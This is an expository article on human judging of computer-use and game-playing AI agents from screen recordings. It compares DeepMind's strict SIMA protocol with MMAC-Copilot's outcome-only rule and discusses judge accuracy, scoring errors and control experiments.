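# Human expert judging of computer-use agents from screen recordings

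## Why some computer tasks need a human judge

A computer-use agent, or GUI agent (for graphical user interface, the windows, buttons and menus on a screen), is an AI system that carries out instructions by reading a screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and similar actions, roughly as a person would. The main alternative is to control an application through its API, a set of commands that its makers publish for other programs to use. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents*, that makers do not always provide such commands, whereas most software has a screen. In their example, an agent given one request might pull text from Word documents, look through photos, summarise web pages, read PDFs, build slides in PowerPoint and send the slides through Teams.

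Researchers measure how good a computer-use agent is by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes. A program can often do the counting, but sometimes no program can tell whether the agent did what the user asked, so a person has to watch a video of the attempt and decide. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) described an influential way of doing this for SIMA, Google DeepMind's agent for video games. A few weeks later, *MMAC-Copilot* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied it to desktop software. The papers differ on whether an agent has succeeded if it first does something irrelevant and then reaches the goal.

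### One run, from instruction to final screen

Song and colleagues illustrate their system, MMAC-Copilot, with a request to play "Love Story" in Spotify on a Mac. The system divides the work among several AI models. A planner drafts the steps. A programmer opens Spotify with a typed command, and a viewer, which works from screenshots, clicks the search box, enters the title and clicks play. After each step, another model checks a new screenshot for the intended change, and the planner revises the plan if something went wrong. The system stops when the last step needs no correction. If all went well, the final screen shows Spotify playing the song.

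One such attempt by an agent at one task, from the starting state to the stop, is called a run. Most agents use fewer parts, but the cycle is much the same. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, with 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop. It describes the cycle as a loop. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot and outputs an action, such as a click on a particular pixel. The computer carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL because it classes the task as impossible, or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the paper's experiments. Everything happens on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset to the same starting point for the next agent.

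After a run, an evaluator can examine the changes to the machine and the recording of the run. The changes can include new files, different settings or an altered record in an application. The recording is a video or an ordered set of screenshots. An automatic check is a program that tests for success by reading the application's state or the text on the screen. From here on, a judge is a person who decides from the recording whether the agent did the task. A model judge is an AI model that makes the same decision from the recording or the log of actions. The success rate is the share of runs that count as successes, whichever of the three decides.

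### What a program can check and what it cannot

Code can judge a task well when the task specifies a result that the computer stores. Xie and colleagues wrote checks for whether the browser still holds cookies from Amazon, whether a table that the agent produced is accurate, and whether the agent has reached the right page of an application. The 369 tasks needed 134 different evaluation functions, and the team had to use reverse-engineering tools to decrypt account details in the email program Thunderbird. They built most of the benchmark on Ubuntu and its open-source applications, partly because setup and checking code can access them more easily. That was sensible, but tasks that researchers picked partly for ease of checking are not a fair sample of what people do at their computers.

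The SIMA paper includes the instruction "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot". A commercial video game is unlikely to record that a pile of rocks marks anything. It also doesn't expose its internal data, so a checking program cannot look up where the rocks are. Even with that data, somebody would have to decide in advance how many rocks make a pile and how close to the spot they must be. A person watching the video can usually see whether the agent has marked the spot with a pile of rocks.

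Abi Raad and colleagues used code to judge tasks wherever they could. In DeepMind's own research environments, a program can read the environment's true state and confirm, for example, that the agent has lifted the green cube. For two commercial games, No Man's Sky and Valheim, they used optical character recognition, software that reads text from an image, because both games display a message when a player collects a resource such as carbon or wood. This works only for events that the game's designers chose to announce. Human judges evaluated everything else, which the researchers describe as their most general method but also their slowest and most expensive.

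Desktop software can be just as closed. One of the requests in Song and colleagues' own benchmark is to join a video meeting by its number in VooV Meeting, a version of Tencent Meeting, and then turn on the camera. They chose this application, along with Netflix, Spotify and the game Genshin Impact, because outside programs cannot typically control it through the standard interfaces of Windows. An application that takes no commands from other programs will generally not answer their questions either, so a checking program has no direct way to find out whether the camera is on in that meeting. A determined engineer might get part of the answer from the operating system, which knows that some application is using the camera, but that leaves open whether the agent joined the right meeting. Somebody watching the recording sees the meeting number go in and the picture appear. (The boundary moves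 with effort, as the Thunderbird case suggests. For a test with dozens of applications, the effort may not be worth it.)

Code sometimes can't settle whether a task was done correctly even when it can read the application's files. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications and scored all of them with code. They give the example of Draw.io, a diagram program, where code can list the boxes, labels and connectors in a drawing but may not reliably establish that an arrow visibly joins the two boxes the user meant. They found 17 tasks with at least one criterion that code might not reliably check, and left them out of the benchmark. This small number probably understates how common the problem is in ordinary work, because the team favoured tasks with a reliable method of checking when it filled gaps in its coverage.

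Taste and tact are hard to score for a different reason, because no stored value corresponds to them. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long office and professional tasks from the XLANG Lab, scores whether an edited image meets visual requirements and whether an email suits its context. Model judges score these points using yes-or-no checklists, and the points make up 11.53% of the total score. A task that code cannot score therefore needs a judge that can look at the result and interpret the instruction. That judge need not be a person, although until recently only people could do this dependably.

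### What a test with human judges has to settle

Before anyone watches the recordings, whoever organises the test has to make a series of decisions, and each can change the score.

- Who judges? A newcomer to a game may not recognise the item that the agent was supposed to craft. Both 2024 papers therefore set an expertise threshold, a minimum of experience with the application: 16 hours for SIMA, 20 for MMAC-Copilot.
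- What do the judges see? Usually only the recording, and that is not always enough. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) separates tasks that screenshots can verify from those that require a look at settings hidden from view or at the files the agent has produced. An agent may also make a mistake that is on the screen but tiny, such as typing two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, a case that Wei and colleagues describe.
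- What counts as success? An irrelevant action is one that the instruction did not call for, harmful or not. Under SIMA's strict rule, a run that begins with irrelevant actions fails even if the agent then completes the task. Under MMAC-Copilot's outcome-only rule, judges ignore such actions and ask only whether the agent reached the goal.
- When does a run stop? An agent that may try forever will sometimes succeed by luck, so most tests have a step cap, a limit on actions, rounds or time after which an unfinished run counts as a failure. MMAC-Copilot's was 30 rounds. Some time limits in *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team's report on its later agent, were as short as three seconds, and human players often failed to finish in the time allowed.
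- How many judges watch each recording? *SIMA 2* collected five independent ratings per video, for the stated reason that raters do not always agree. (The usual measure of agreement between two judges is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance: 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.)
- How do their votes combine? Suppose three of five judges see a success. A majority rule passes the run, a rule of unanimity fails it, and an average gives it 0.6.

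Papers openly contradict each other on what counts as success, so the same recording can pass under one paper's instructions and fail under another's. Expertise thresholds and caps also differ between papers, though it is unclear how much the exact figures matter. Disagreement about the number of judges is mostly about money, because every extra rating means paying another person to watch the same video. Papers disagree about what judges should see once model judges are involved, since models can work from logs that no person would want to read. The method of combining votes gets the least attention, although it could change the score as much as any of the other choices in a test with many split votes.

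### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A false positive is a failed run that the judge or the check scores as a success, and a false negative is a successful run scored as a failure. In a hypothetical set of ten runs of the meeting task, one judge applies the outcome-only rule. Runs 5 and 6 are false negatives because the camera picture appears only in the last second of the video and the judge misses it. Run 7 is a false positive because the agent turns the camera on in the wrong meeting and the judge does not notice the meeting number.

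| Runs | Camera on in the right meeting? | Judge's verdict | The verdict is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes | Success | Correct |
| 5, 6 | Yes | Failure | A false negative |
| 7 | No | Success | A false positive |
| 8, 9, 10 | No | Failure | Correct |

The agent completed the task in six of ten runs, but the judge reported five successes. If the judge had also wrongly passed run 8, it would have reported the correct success rate of 60%, even though four of its ten verdicts would have been wrong. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are correct.

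Automatic checks produce both false positives and false negatives. *OSWorld 2.0* gives a hypothetical false positive: a user asks for the shortest walking route, and an agent gets credit for a driving route because the check covers only the waypoints. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined recordings of 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models labelled every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The agent had completed the task in 16 runs (10.7%). In one, it correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among a book forum's top ten posts, but the check rejected the answer. In 7 more runs (4.7%), the task was broken; one asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery data. If the same 10.7% error rate applied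 to an agent marked as failing half its tasks, the checks would be missing successes on about 5% of all its tasks. The audit could not measure false positives because it sampled only runs already marked as failures.

People settled the hard cases in that audit. Researchers turn to people when code and a recording disagree, but when people do the scoring, usually only more people can check their verdicts. Whether a verdict is correct also depends on the rule for success. If the agent in run 1 had first opened the wrong menu, a "success" verdict would be correct under the outcome-only rule and a false positive under the strict one.

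### What the score is used for

The most visible use of benchmark scores is to rank agents. On their own benchmark, Song and colleagues reported an average success rate of 70.32% for MMAC-Copilot, compared with 35.07% for FRIDAY and 14.65% for UFO. A few wrong verdicts would not overturn a lead that large, but they could easily reverse the order of two agents a few points apart, particularly if the errors affect one agent more than the other. For example, a check that recognises only the usual way of doing a task penalises an agent that finds an unusual one. Dong and colleagues warn that leaderboards that don't separate scoring errors from the agents' own failures will rank systems wrongly.

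Researchers also use human verdicts as the standard for tuning model judges. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) bases its benchmark on more than 67,000 human annotations and uses model judges to score over 2,800 intermediate goals.

A tuned model judge can then be used to train agents. *SIMA 2* used game trajectories with human ratings to help calibrate its reward models, which score an agent's behaviour so that it can learn from the better attempts. In the self-improvement experiments, Google's Gemini model scored each video from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team adjusted Gemini's instructions until its scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of recordings, then trained the agent on its own scored attempts. A false positive during this training rewards a failure and makes the agent more likely to repeat it. The scoring guide also covered "directedness", meaning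 the absence of unnecessary actions, so an agent could lose points in training for taking a detour on its way to the goal.

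## DeepMind's protocol: expert players and a strict rule

Before DeepMind's researchers asked people to judge recordings, they tested agents live in the Playhouse, a simulated house full of furniture and movable objects. One player (the setter) gives instructions or asks questions, and another (the solver) responds. In these tests, a person played the setter and judged how well the agent did as the solver. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, regarded these sessions as the closest measure of their goal, an agent that works well with people. But the sessions were slow and expensive. Each agent went through about 2,200 five-minute sessions on average, or more than 180 hours of play. The scores were also hard to interpret, because people were inconsistent from one session to the next and tended to give easier instructions to weaker agents.

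The team replaced live sessions with the Standardised Test Suite, in which every agent faces the same situations and people still judge the results, but from recordings. SIMA's protocol, two years later, takes the same basic approach.

### Replaying a scene and handing over control

Abramson and colleagues assembled the suite from a month of recorded play between pairs of people, none of which they had used for training. They chose ten scenarios in each of 16 categories, such as lifting objects, arranging them and answering yes-or-no questions, and made sure that each category had easy and difficult ones. A test of one scenario runs like this:

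- The simulator replays the opening of the original recording. The agent receives everything that the human solver saw, but its actions are the ones that the human took.
- At a fixed point, such as the moment after the instruction, the agent takes control and acts for a set length of time. The setter stands still, since nobody is there to play the part.
- An annotator watches a video of the result, skipping backwards and forwards as needed, and places one marker at the moment of success or failure.

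The team ran each scenario ten times, which gave 1,600 recordings per agent. The agent's score was the share that annotators marked as successes.

In one scenario, the setter asks the solver to take a pillow and touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle. One agent picked up a pillow and touched the correct candle with it. Another picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it. The second agent responded to "touch" and "yellow candle" but missed how the parts of the instruction fitted together. Anyone watching the video can see this mistake, but couldn't identify it from a score alone.

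Annotators marked the first success or failure they saw, so they recorded a failure if the agent failed before it succeeded. This looks like an early version of SIMA's strict rule. Abramson and colleagues do not explain what counts as a failure when the agent can still complete the task, though picking up the wrong object is a likely case.

### How well recordings replaced live tests

To test whether the suite could replace live sessions, the team ranked a group of agents by each method and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The agents were variants of a small neural network trained to copy human players, and they would look primitive now.

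The suite's correlation with live evaluation was 0.81. The correlation was 0.64 for scripted tasks, for which researchers write both the instruction and a program that detects success, and 0.46 for log probabilities, which measure how well an agent predicts a person's recorded actions.

Abramson and colleagues explained why log probability and scripted tasks gave weaker results. Log probability gives every moment equal weight, but a person in the Playhouse does nothing at most moments, so the one grasp that decides the task barely affects the average. Scripted tasks cover a narrow range of behaviour and need a precise definition even of "lifting" an object. A question like "what are you looking at right now" has too many good answers for a simple program to score.

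The comparison favours human judging of recordings, though less decisively than it appears from the three numbers. The published significance levels imply that the comparison covered only about 20 agents, so part of the gap between 0.81 and 0.64 could be chance. The team had also modelled the suite's categories on the prompts people received in live sessions, so some of the suite's advantage may come from similar tasks rather than human judges. However, the live scores were themselves noisy, so even a perfect test would not have matched them exactly.

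Judging recordings took less than a sixth of the human hours that live evaluation did. If live evaluation took 180 hours, judging the 1,600 recordings took at most 30 hours, or about a minute each. With 25% fewer annotators, the team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month, and it had tested more than 500 by the time it published. It could also test an agent too large to respond in real time, because no one was waiting for the agent's responses.

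### How accurate the annotators were

The team kept a set of reference episodes, recordings for which it already had the correct verdict, and served them to annotators at random. Annotators achieved close to 90% balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on true successes and their accuracy on true failures. (Plain accuracy would flatter an annotator who failed everything, if most of the recordings happened to be failures.)

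An error rate of about 10% need not change how agents rank. Suppose annotators correctly judge 90% of successes and 90% of failures. An agent that truly succeeds in 80 of 100 runs gets 72 correct passes and 2 mistaken ones, so it scores 74%. An agent that succeeds in 60 scores 58%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the better agent still ranks higher. This assumes that annotators make errors at the same rate for both agents, which is doubtful if one of them fails in ways that are harder to spot.

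The team also looked at where human verdicts went wrong. Human players averaged only about 73% on the suite, although experts could get close to 100%. Abramson and colleagues reviewed 100 human attempts that annotators had marked as failures:

| Source of the failure | What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Made no attempt at the task | 25 |
| Player | Was imprecise or not paying attention | 19 |
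| Player | Ran out of time | 13 |
| Player | Could not control the character | 2 |
| Annotator | Was too strict about what completes the task | 15 |
| Annotator | Faced an ambiguous case, such as a disputed shade of pink | 15 |
| Annotator | Marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |

So 41 of the 100 failures had more to do with the judging than with the playing. This is compatible with 90% accuracy, because players failed about 27% of the time, and 41% of 27% is about 11% of all attempts. The review covered only recordings marked as failures, so it could not measure how often annotators passed a run that should have failed.

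In 2022 the team classed excessive strictness as a source of human error. Some annotators had rejected a row of potted plants because the plants were lying on their sides, and others had penalised a player for typing an unnecessary message into the chat. By 2024, SIMA's judges had instructions to be strict about much the same kind of behaviour.

### Turning commercial games into tests

The suite depends on restarting a simulated world at an exact moment. DeepMind could do that in the Playhouse with considerable engineering work, but commercial games don't allow it. For SIMA, Abi Raad and colleagues instead collected save files from expert players and wrote scripts that install a game, start it, get through the main menu and load the chosen file.

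A task combines a saved game, which sets the starting state, with an instruction. *Modern Video Games as a Testbed for Developing Generalist AI Agents*, a set of slides by SIMA team member Joe Marino, adds a success criterion that is either true or false. In the research environments, a line of code checks the position of an object. For a task such as going upstairs in a commercial game, a person judges whether the agent is now upstairs.

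The team chose tasks by starting with a list of common English verbs and adding verbs that had come up while people played the games and tried out the agents. The instructions range from "turn left" to "take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay". The full set, including tasks that code could judge, had 1,485 tasks across seven environments and nine skill categories. Starting from what people might ask for helps keep a benchmark from containing only what is easy to check. Human judges made this approach possible because the team did not have to write a check for every verb.

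Abi Raad and colleagues trained the agent mainly on tasks that take less than about ten seconds, which is short by present standards, so a judge would usually have had only a brief stretch of play to assess. Each game needed its own graphics processor, loaded slowly and kept running while the agent computed its next action. Probably for these reasons, the agent had only one attempt at each task in the commercial games, whereas the Playhouse agents had ten at each scenario. The team did average the results of three separately trained copies of the agent. Several judges watching the same attempt can correct one another's mistakes, but they can't tell from one attempt whether the agent was lucky.

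### Experienced players and repeated ratings

SIMA's 16-hour threshold applied to the specific game a person was judging, and judges had often played that game over several weeks. Experience with Valheim did not qualify anyone to judge Satisfactory, a game about building factories on an alien planet. Knowing the game hardly matters for judging "turn left", but one instruction in No Man's Sky was to "compare the crafting cost of antimatter and antimatter housing", and a judge who did not know the game's menus could easily miss whether the agent had found both costs. Abi Raad and colleagues do not explain why they chose 16 hours.

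Several judges, typically five, rated each video to make the assessment more reliable. For No Man's Sky and Valheim, the team combined these ratings with automatic checks of on-screen text. It seems to have relied on judges alone for Satisfactory and Goat Simulator 3.

This procedure is more careful than what most tests of the time used for tasks without an automatic check, but the published account omits some details another team would need to repeat it. Abi Raad and colleagues do not report how they combined the five ratings or how often judges agreed, and they do not define an irrelevant action. They do acknowledge that judges disagreed on the more ambiguous tasks, and that a score of 100% may therefore be impossible.

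### Why a detour counts as a failure

Abi Raad and colleagues say the strict rule, under which an early irrelevant action fails the run, is meant to encourage strict evaluation, and they give no other reason for it. The rest of their method suggests another, because they wanted to know whether the agent was following language or just doing what the scene suggested.

The team gives the example of a room with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot. An agent in that room may cut the carrot without being asked, so it could pass a test with the instruction "cut the carrot on the cutting board" without understanding the instruction. The team therefore wanted scenes that allow many different actions and, ideally, several instructions for the same starting state.

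In the research environments, where code could judge the runs, the team enforced this directly. Many tasks included distractors, objects the agent was supposed to leave alone. If the agent interacted with one, the run ended as a failure, even if the agent might have completed the task later. Other tests interrupted the agent with a new goal to see whether it would switch. The strict rule looks like a version of the distractor test that a person can apply to gameplay video. This is an inference, but it justifies the rule much better than a general preference for high standards does.

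To see what the rule adds, suppose a saved game opens in a kitchen where the agent can cut a carrot, open the fridge, light the stove or pick up a plate. The testers load it four times and ask for a different action each time. Three agents take the test, each with enough time to do all four actions.

| What the agent does | Score under the outcome-only rule | Score under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
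| Cuts the carrot, whatever the instruction | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Does all four things in the same order, whatever the instruction | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Does what the instruction asks | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Varying the instruction exposes the agent that always cuts the carrot, but not the agent that does everything. Judges will give the second agent full marks, just as they would an agent that understood every instruction, unless they consider what it did before reaching the goal. This is the best argument for the strict rule, and it is strongest for agents like DeepMind's in 2024, which had learned by imitating human play and might well produce plausible behaviour unrelated to the instruction.

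The argument is weaker for an agent that understands the instruction, makes one slip and recovers. In a single recording, such an agent can look just like one that is trying everything, because both do something irrelevant and then do the right thing. The strict rule counts both as failures. DeepMind accepted this drawback so that an agent could not raise its score by wandering around until it stumbled on the goal.

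### An agent that never receives the instruction

As a control, the SIMA team also trained a version of the agent that saw the screen but received no language instructions, and tested it in the same way. If this agent had done well, it would have shown that the tasks could be solved just by behaving plausibly in each scene.

The version of the agent without language did very poorly. Abi Raad and colleagues compared it with the full agent using permutation tests, which shuffle the results between two agents to see how often chance alone would produce such a large difference. The probability was below 0.001 in every environment. On a separate set of No Man's Sky tasks that judges scored, the full agent succeeded 34% of the time, the version without language 11%, and experienced human players 60%.

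This is good evidence that the tasks as a whole tested language, but it doesn't show that each one did. The 11% is not negligible. An agent that receives no instruction can still pass "walk forward" by walking forward, which is a natural thing to do at the start of a game. Marino notes that all of SIMA's evaluations depend on language, but to varying degrees.

The Standardised Test Suite had shown why such controls are worth running. One of the Playhouse agents had no vision, yet it did reasonably well at answering questions about the house. Many questions had only a few possible answers, such as yes or no, and the agent could give the ones that were common in its training data. It failed almost completely at carrying out instructions. Without this blind agent, the researchers might have taken a respectable score on the questions as evidence that their other agents were looking at the room.

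The no-language control does not show how much the strict rule matters, because Abi Raad and colleagues scored both agents under their usual procedure and did not publish results under a more lenient one. If the agent without language often reached the goal after wandering about, the strict rule was responsible for much of its low score. If it rarely reached the goal at all, the choice of tasks was enough to explain the score. Scoring the existing recordings under both rules would be an easy way to find out.

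### What changed with SIMA 2

By December 2025, DeepMind had a much more capable agent and relied more on code to evaluate it. *SIMA 2* describes an agent built on Google's Gemini model that can reason about an instruction, hold a conversation and take directions from a sketch. The SIMA Team increased the number of automatically scored tasks, often by a factor of ten or more, and also expanded the human-judged set.

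Six games still needed judges: Goat Simulator 3, Hydroneer, No Man's Sky, Satisfactory, Valheim and Wobbly Life. All six also had automatic tests, and the judges handled tasks for which a test was hard to write. Space Engineers, which was new to the training set, had only automatic tests. So did ASKA and Minecraft, which the team held back from training to measure how well the agent coped with unfamiliar worlds.

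On the human-judged tasks, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players. It beat SIMA 1 in all six games. The SIMA Team shows the individual scores in bar charts, without percentages in the text. When DeepMind announced SIMA 2, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported completion rates of 65% for SIMA 2, 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people. Those are overall figures, and nothing indicates that they specifically describe the human-judged tasks.

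The human players had experience of the games from helping to collect training data, and they attempted the same tasks under the same time limits as the agents, which makes the comparison fairer. They also attempted the tasks without time limits, and their recordings also received five independent ratings. SIMA 1 took the new test as well. According to the announcement of *SIMA 2*, this test was much harder than the original, so SIMA 1's lower score in 2025 than in 2024 does not show that the agent became worse.

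SIMA 2 also roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate on both the human-judged and the automatically scored tasks. This is reassuring, because biased judges would be unlikely to produce the same ratio as a set of programs. But the agreement is between averages on different tasks, so it is weak evidence about individual verdicts.

*SIMA 2* does not make clear how much of the 2024 procedure the judges still followed. Each rating was either success or failure, but neither the main text nor the appendices explain how five ratings were combined into one result. The paper mentions tutorials on game controls and annotation for the people who supplied its data, but it does not mention a minimum number of hours for raters or the strict rule.

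| | Standardised Test Suite (2022) | SIMA (2024) | SIMA 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum experience for judges | Not reported | 16 hours in the game | Not reported |
| Ratings per recording | Not reported | Typically 5 | 5 |
| Attempts per task | 10 | 1 in commercial games, for each of three trained copies | Not reported for human-judged tasks |
| A mistake or irrelevant action before success | Failure, if the agent "fails before it succeeds" | Failure | Not reported |
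| How ratings combine | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Accuracy or agreement of judges | Close to 90% balanced accuracy | Not reported | Not reported |

DeepMind was still interested in stray behaviour. Some of the new automatic tests limited what the agent could do after completing a task, and the Gemini model that scored recordings for training took unnecessary actions into account. The human raters may therefore have kept the strict rule too, but the SIMA Team may equally have dropped it once its agent could plainly understand instructions. SIMA 1, SIMA 2 and people can still be compared either way, provided that raters used the same rule for all three. The success rates themselves are harder to interpret, because a more lenient rule would raise them by an unknown amount.

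The lack of any accuracy figure after 2022 is a bigger weakness. The 90% figure comes from annotators who watched agents in a simulated house that DeepMind had designed, where mistakes were often as obvious as picking up a candle instead of a pillow. SIMA's judges watched more complicated games, but they had more experience and rated each video several times. These differences could have made their verdicts more or less accurate, and testing the judges on a new set of reference episodes would have shown which.

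## The outcome-only protocol for desktop applications

Song and colleagues tested MMAC-Copilot on VIBench (Visual Interaction Benchmark), their own small set of requests for games, entertainment and office software on Windows. They posted their paper in April 2024 and revised it in March 2025. They write that their human evaluation follows SIMA's method, and it does keep the experienced judges and the recordings. But they do not mention that they reversed DeepMind's instruction on irrelevant actions.

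### The requests

An appendix lists requests for eight applications. The games are the shooters PUBG and Valorant and the adventure game Genshin Impact. The office applications are DingTalk, a workplace messaging service, and Tencent Meeting. The recreation applications are Spotify, Netflix and presumably Steam, a shop and library for computer games.

Most requests are short. The agent has to send a message, create a group, copy a meeting invitation or open the friends list in Steam. A few game requests name the key to press, as in "Ride on vehicle [Press F]", though it is unclear whether the agent saw the words in brackets.

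### Success as a matter of the final state

Song and colleagues define success formally. A run starts in a state S₀, which covers what is on the screen and the actions available there, and the user makes a request R. The agent takes actions a₁, a₂ and so on, each of which moves the system to a new state, until the run ends in a final state S_f. The run succeeds if S_f satisfies R. The condition doesn't include the actions, so two runs with the same request and the same final state get the same verdict.

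SIMA's strict rule does not fit this form because it depends on the agent's actions. In the same notation, it would require that the agent satisfy R at some point in the run and take no irrelevant action before then. A judge has to review every action up to that point and decide whether the instruction called for it.

The outcome-only rule is a plain-language version of the formal definition for VIBench's judges. Song and colleagues describe the judges' 20 hours with an application as expert-level familiarity but give no evidence for the figure.

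The stated purpose of the 30-round cap was to minimise subjectivity, presumably because judges then didn't have to decide when an agent had had enough time. The cap doesn't help them decide whether the agent did a finished task properly. Song and colleagues also don't define a round, which matters when the agents being compared divide up their work differently.

The formal definition suits office software better than games. "Turn on camera" produces a state that lasts until somebody changes it, but "Shoot", one of the Valorant requests, is an event that may leave little trace in the last frame of the video beyond one bullet fewer in the magazine. A judge has to watch the middle of the recording to score it. Judges probably passed any run in which the agent fired, which is sensible but doesn't quite follow the definition.

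The Steam request "Click on store and then click on the search box" has the opposite problem because it specifies the steps. An agent that reached the search box by another route would pass under the formal definition.

### Why ignore irrelevant actions?

Song and colleagues give one reason for judging only the outcome: in practical use, it matters more than the process. This is plausible for much of what people do on a computer. Someone who wants a song to play probably doesn't care if the agent opened the wrong menu first.

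The rule has other advantages that they do not discuss. Like a simple automatic check, it depends on the result, not on how the agent reached it. It also makes the judge's job easier. Desktop applications usually offer several ways to do the same thing, and an agent may open a menu just to see what is in it. Under the strict rule, the judge has to decide whether that was a mistake or a reasonable search.

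DeepMind was probably strict because an agent might do plausible things without following the instruction. That concern also matters less for office software. MMAC-Copilot's planner drafts its steps from the request, and an agent that clicked at random in Tencent Meeting would seldom copy an invitation within 30 rounds.

In the games, though, an agent can still pass a request without understanding it. An agent that keeps clicking the mouse in Valorant, for example, will pass "Shoot". SIMA's researchers tested for this with an agent that received no instructions. Song and colleagues report no such control, so their results don't show how many of the game requests an agent could pass by accident.

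The rule also suits the developers' own system, MMAC-Copilot, which can notice and correct its mistakes. Under the strict rule, some of those recoveries would count as failures. Recovering from mistakes is useful, and there is a fair case for rewarding it, but the developers were choosing the rules for a test of their own agent. The rule's obvious drawback is that judges must ignore irrelevant actions even when they are harmful.

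### The two protocols side by side

| | SIMA (2024) | MMAC-Copilot on VIBench (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,485 in seven environments, some scored by code | 30 listed; the scores imply about 46 |
| Minimum experience for judges | 16 hours in the game | 20 hours in the application |
| What judges see | Recorded video | Recorded video |
| Irrelevant actions | Failure if they come before success | Ignored |
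| Limit on a run | None stated with the judging rules | 30 rounds |
| Total number of judges | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ratings per recording | Typically 5 | Not reported |
| How ratings combine, including ties | Not reported | Not reported |
| Agreement between judges | Not reported | Not reported |
| Blinding | Judges did not know when they were rating human players | Not reported |
| Human baseline | 60% on a set of No Man's Sky tasks | Not reported |
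| Control without instructions | Yes | Not reported |

The missing entries for VIBench matter more than the difference between 16 and 20 hours. If the judges knew which recordings came from the developers' own agent, they may have favored it in close cases. Abi Raad and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in the No Man's Sky tasks by having the judges who rated the agent also rate human players under the same rules, without knowing that the players were human.

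A human baseline would also have made the scores easier to interpret. Song and colleagues quote human results for GAIA, a separate benchmark of questions with short fixed answers, but not for VIBench. A person might also fail to catch a fish in Genshin Impact within 30 rounds, though it is unclear what would count as a round for a person.

### One recording under both rules

One of VIBench's requests is to turn on the camera during a Tencent Meeting call. In a hypothetical recording, the agent first clicks the chat button, which opens the chat panel. It then clicks the camera button, the user's picture appears, and the agent stops with the chat panel still open.

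A judge using the outcome-only rule looks for the picture, finds it and passes the run. The final state also includes the open chat panel, but the panel does not affect the verdict because the request does not mention it.

A judge using the strict rule assesses the run from the beginning and fails it, even though the camera is on, because the agent first opened the chat, which the instruction did not call for. DeepMind's judges seem to have held people to this standard too, since Abi Raad and colleagues attribute some human failures to detours such as opening the starship menu before recharging a mining beam.

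Small changes to the recording bring out other differences between the rules:

| What the agent does | Strict rule | Outcome-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the chat, then turns the camera on | Failure | Success |
| Turns the camera on, then opens the chat | Success | Success |
| Sends a message to everyone in the call, then turns the camera on | Failure | Success |
| Turns the camera on, then off again | Unclear | Failure, by the formal definition |
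| Opens the chat and stops | Failure | Failure |

As Abi Raad and colleagues word it, the strict rule covers only irrelevant actions taken before the requested one. An agent that turns on the camera as asked and then needlessly opens the chat therefore passes under both rules. Under the outcome-only rule, it passes even if it also sends a stray message to the whole meeting.

An agent that turns the camera on and then off again is harder to judge. The camera is off in the final state, so the run fails by the formal definition. But a judge told only to decide whether the agent achieved the objective could reasonably say that it did.

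The same run would probably pass in *RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents cope with disruptions in real interfaces. Its model judge must credit the correct action if the agent performed it at any point in the run, regardless of later errors. This rule makes sense when clicking a button such as "Place Order" can produce an error message that is not the agent's fault. Two tests that both ignore stray actions can therefore give different verdicts on the same run if one checks the final state and the other checks whether the agent performed the correct action.

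### Testing the reported scores

MMAC-Copilot outscored FRIDAY, a general computer agent, and UFO, an agent built for Windows, on VIBench. That result is now dated because MMAC-Copilot ran on early versions of GPT-4 Turbo and its vision model, but the scores are still useful for showing how much this kind of test can establish.

Song and colleagues do not say how many tasks each category contained, but the numbers can be inferred from the percentages. For example, 19 is the smallest number of tasks that can produce a score of 63.16% (12 successes). The table gives the smallest counts that fit each score, except that FRIDAY's and UFO's recreation scores would also fit 7 tasks.

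| Agent | Games | Recreation | Office | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAC-Copilot | 63.16% (12 of 19) | 69.23% (9 of 13) | 78.57% (11 of 14) | 70.32% |
| FRIDAY | 31.58% (6 of 19) | 42.86% (6 of 14) | 30.77% (4 of 13) | 35.07% |
| UFO | 0% (0 of 19) | 28.57% (4 of 14) | 15.38% (2 of 13) | 14.65% |

Each average is the plain mean of the three category scores, so a game request counts for less than an office request. Counting all 46 tasks equally makes little difference, giving 69.6%, 34.8% and 13.0%.

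The task counts differ between rows. MMAC-Copilot's scores imply 13 recreation tasks and 14 office tasks, while the other two agents' scores imply 14 recreation tasks and 13 office tasks. The simplest explanation is that somebody swapped MMAC-Copilot's recreation and office scores, which would leave its average unchanged. If so, the agent did better in recreation than in office software, and the discussion of the results wrongly states the opposite.

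All nine scores also correspond to whole numbers of successes in small sets of tasks. Averaging several judges' ratings for each run would probably have produced some scores that do not. Each run therefore seems to have received a single verdict of success or failure, either from one judge or from the combined votes of several.

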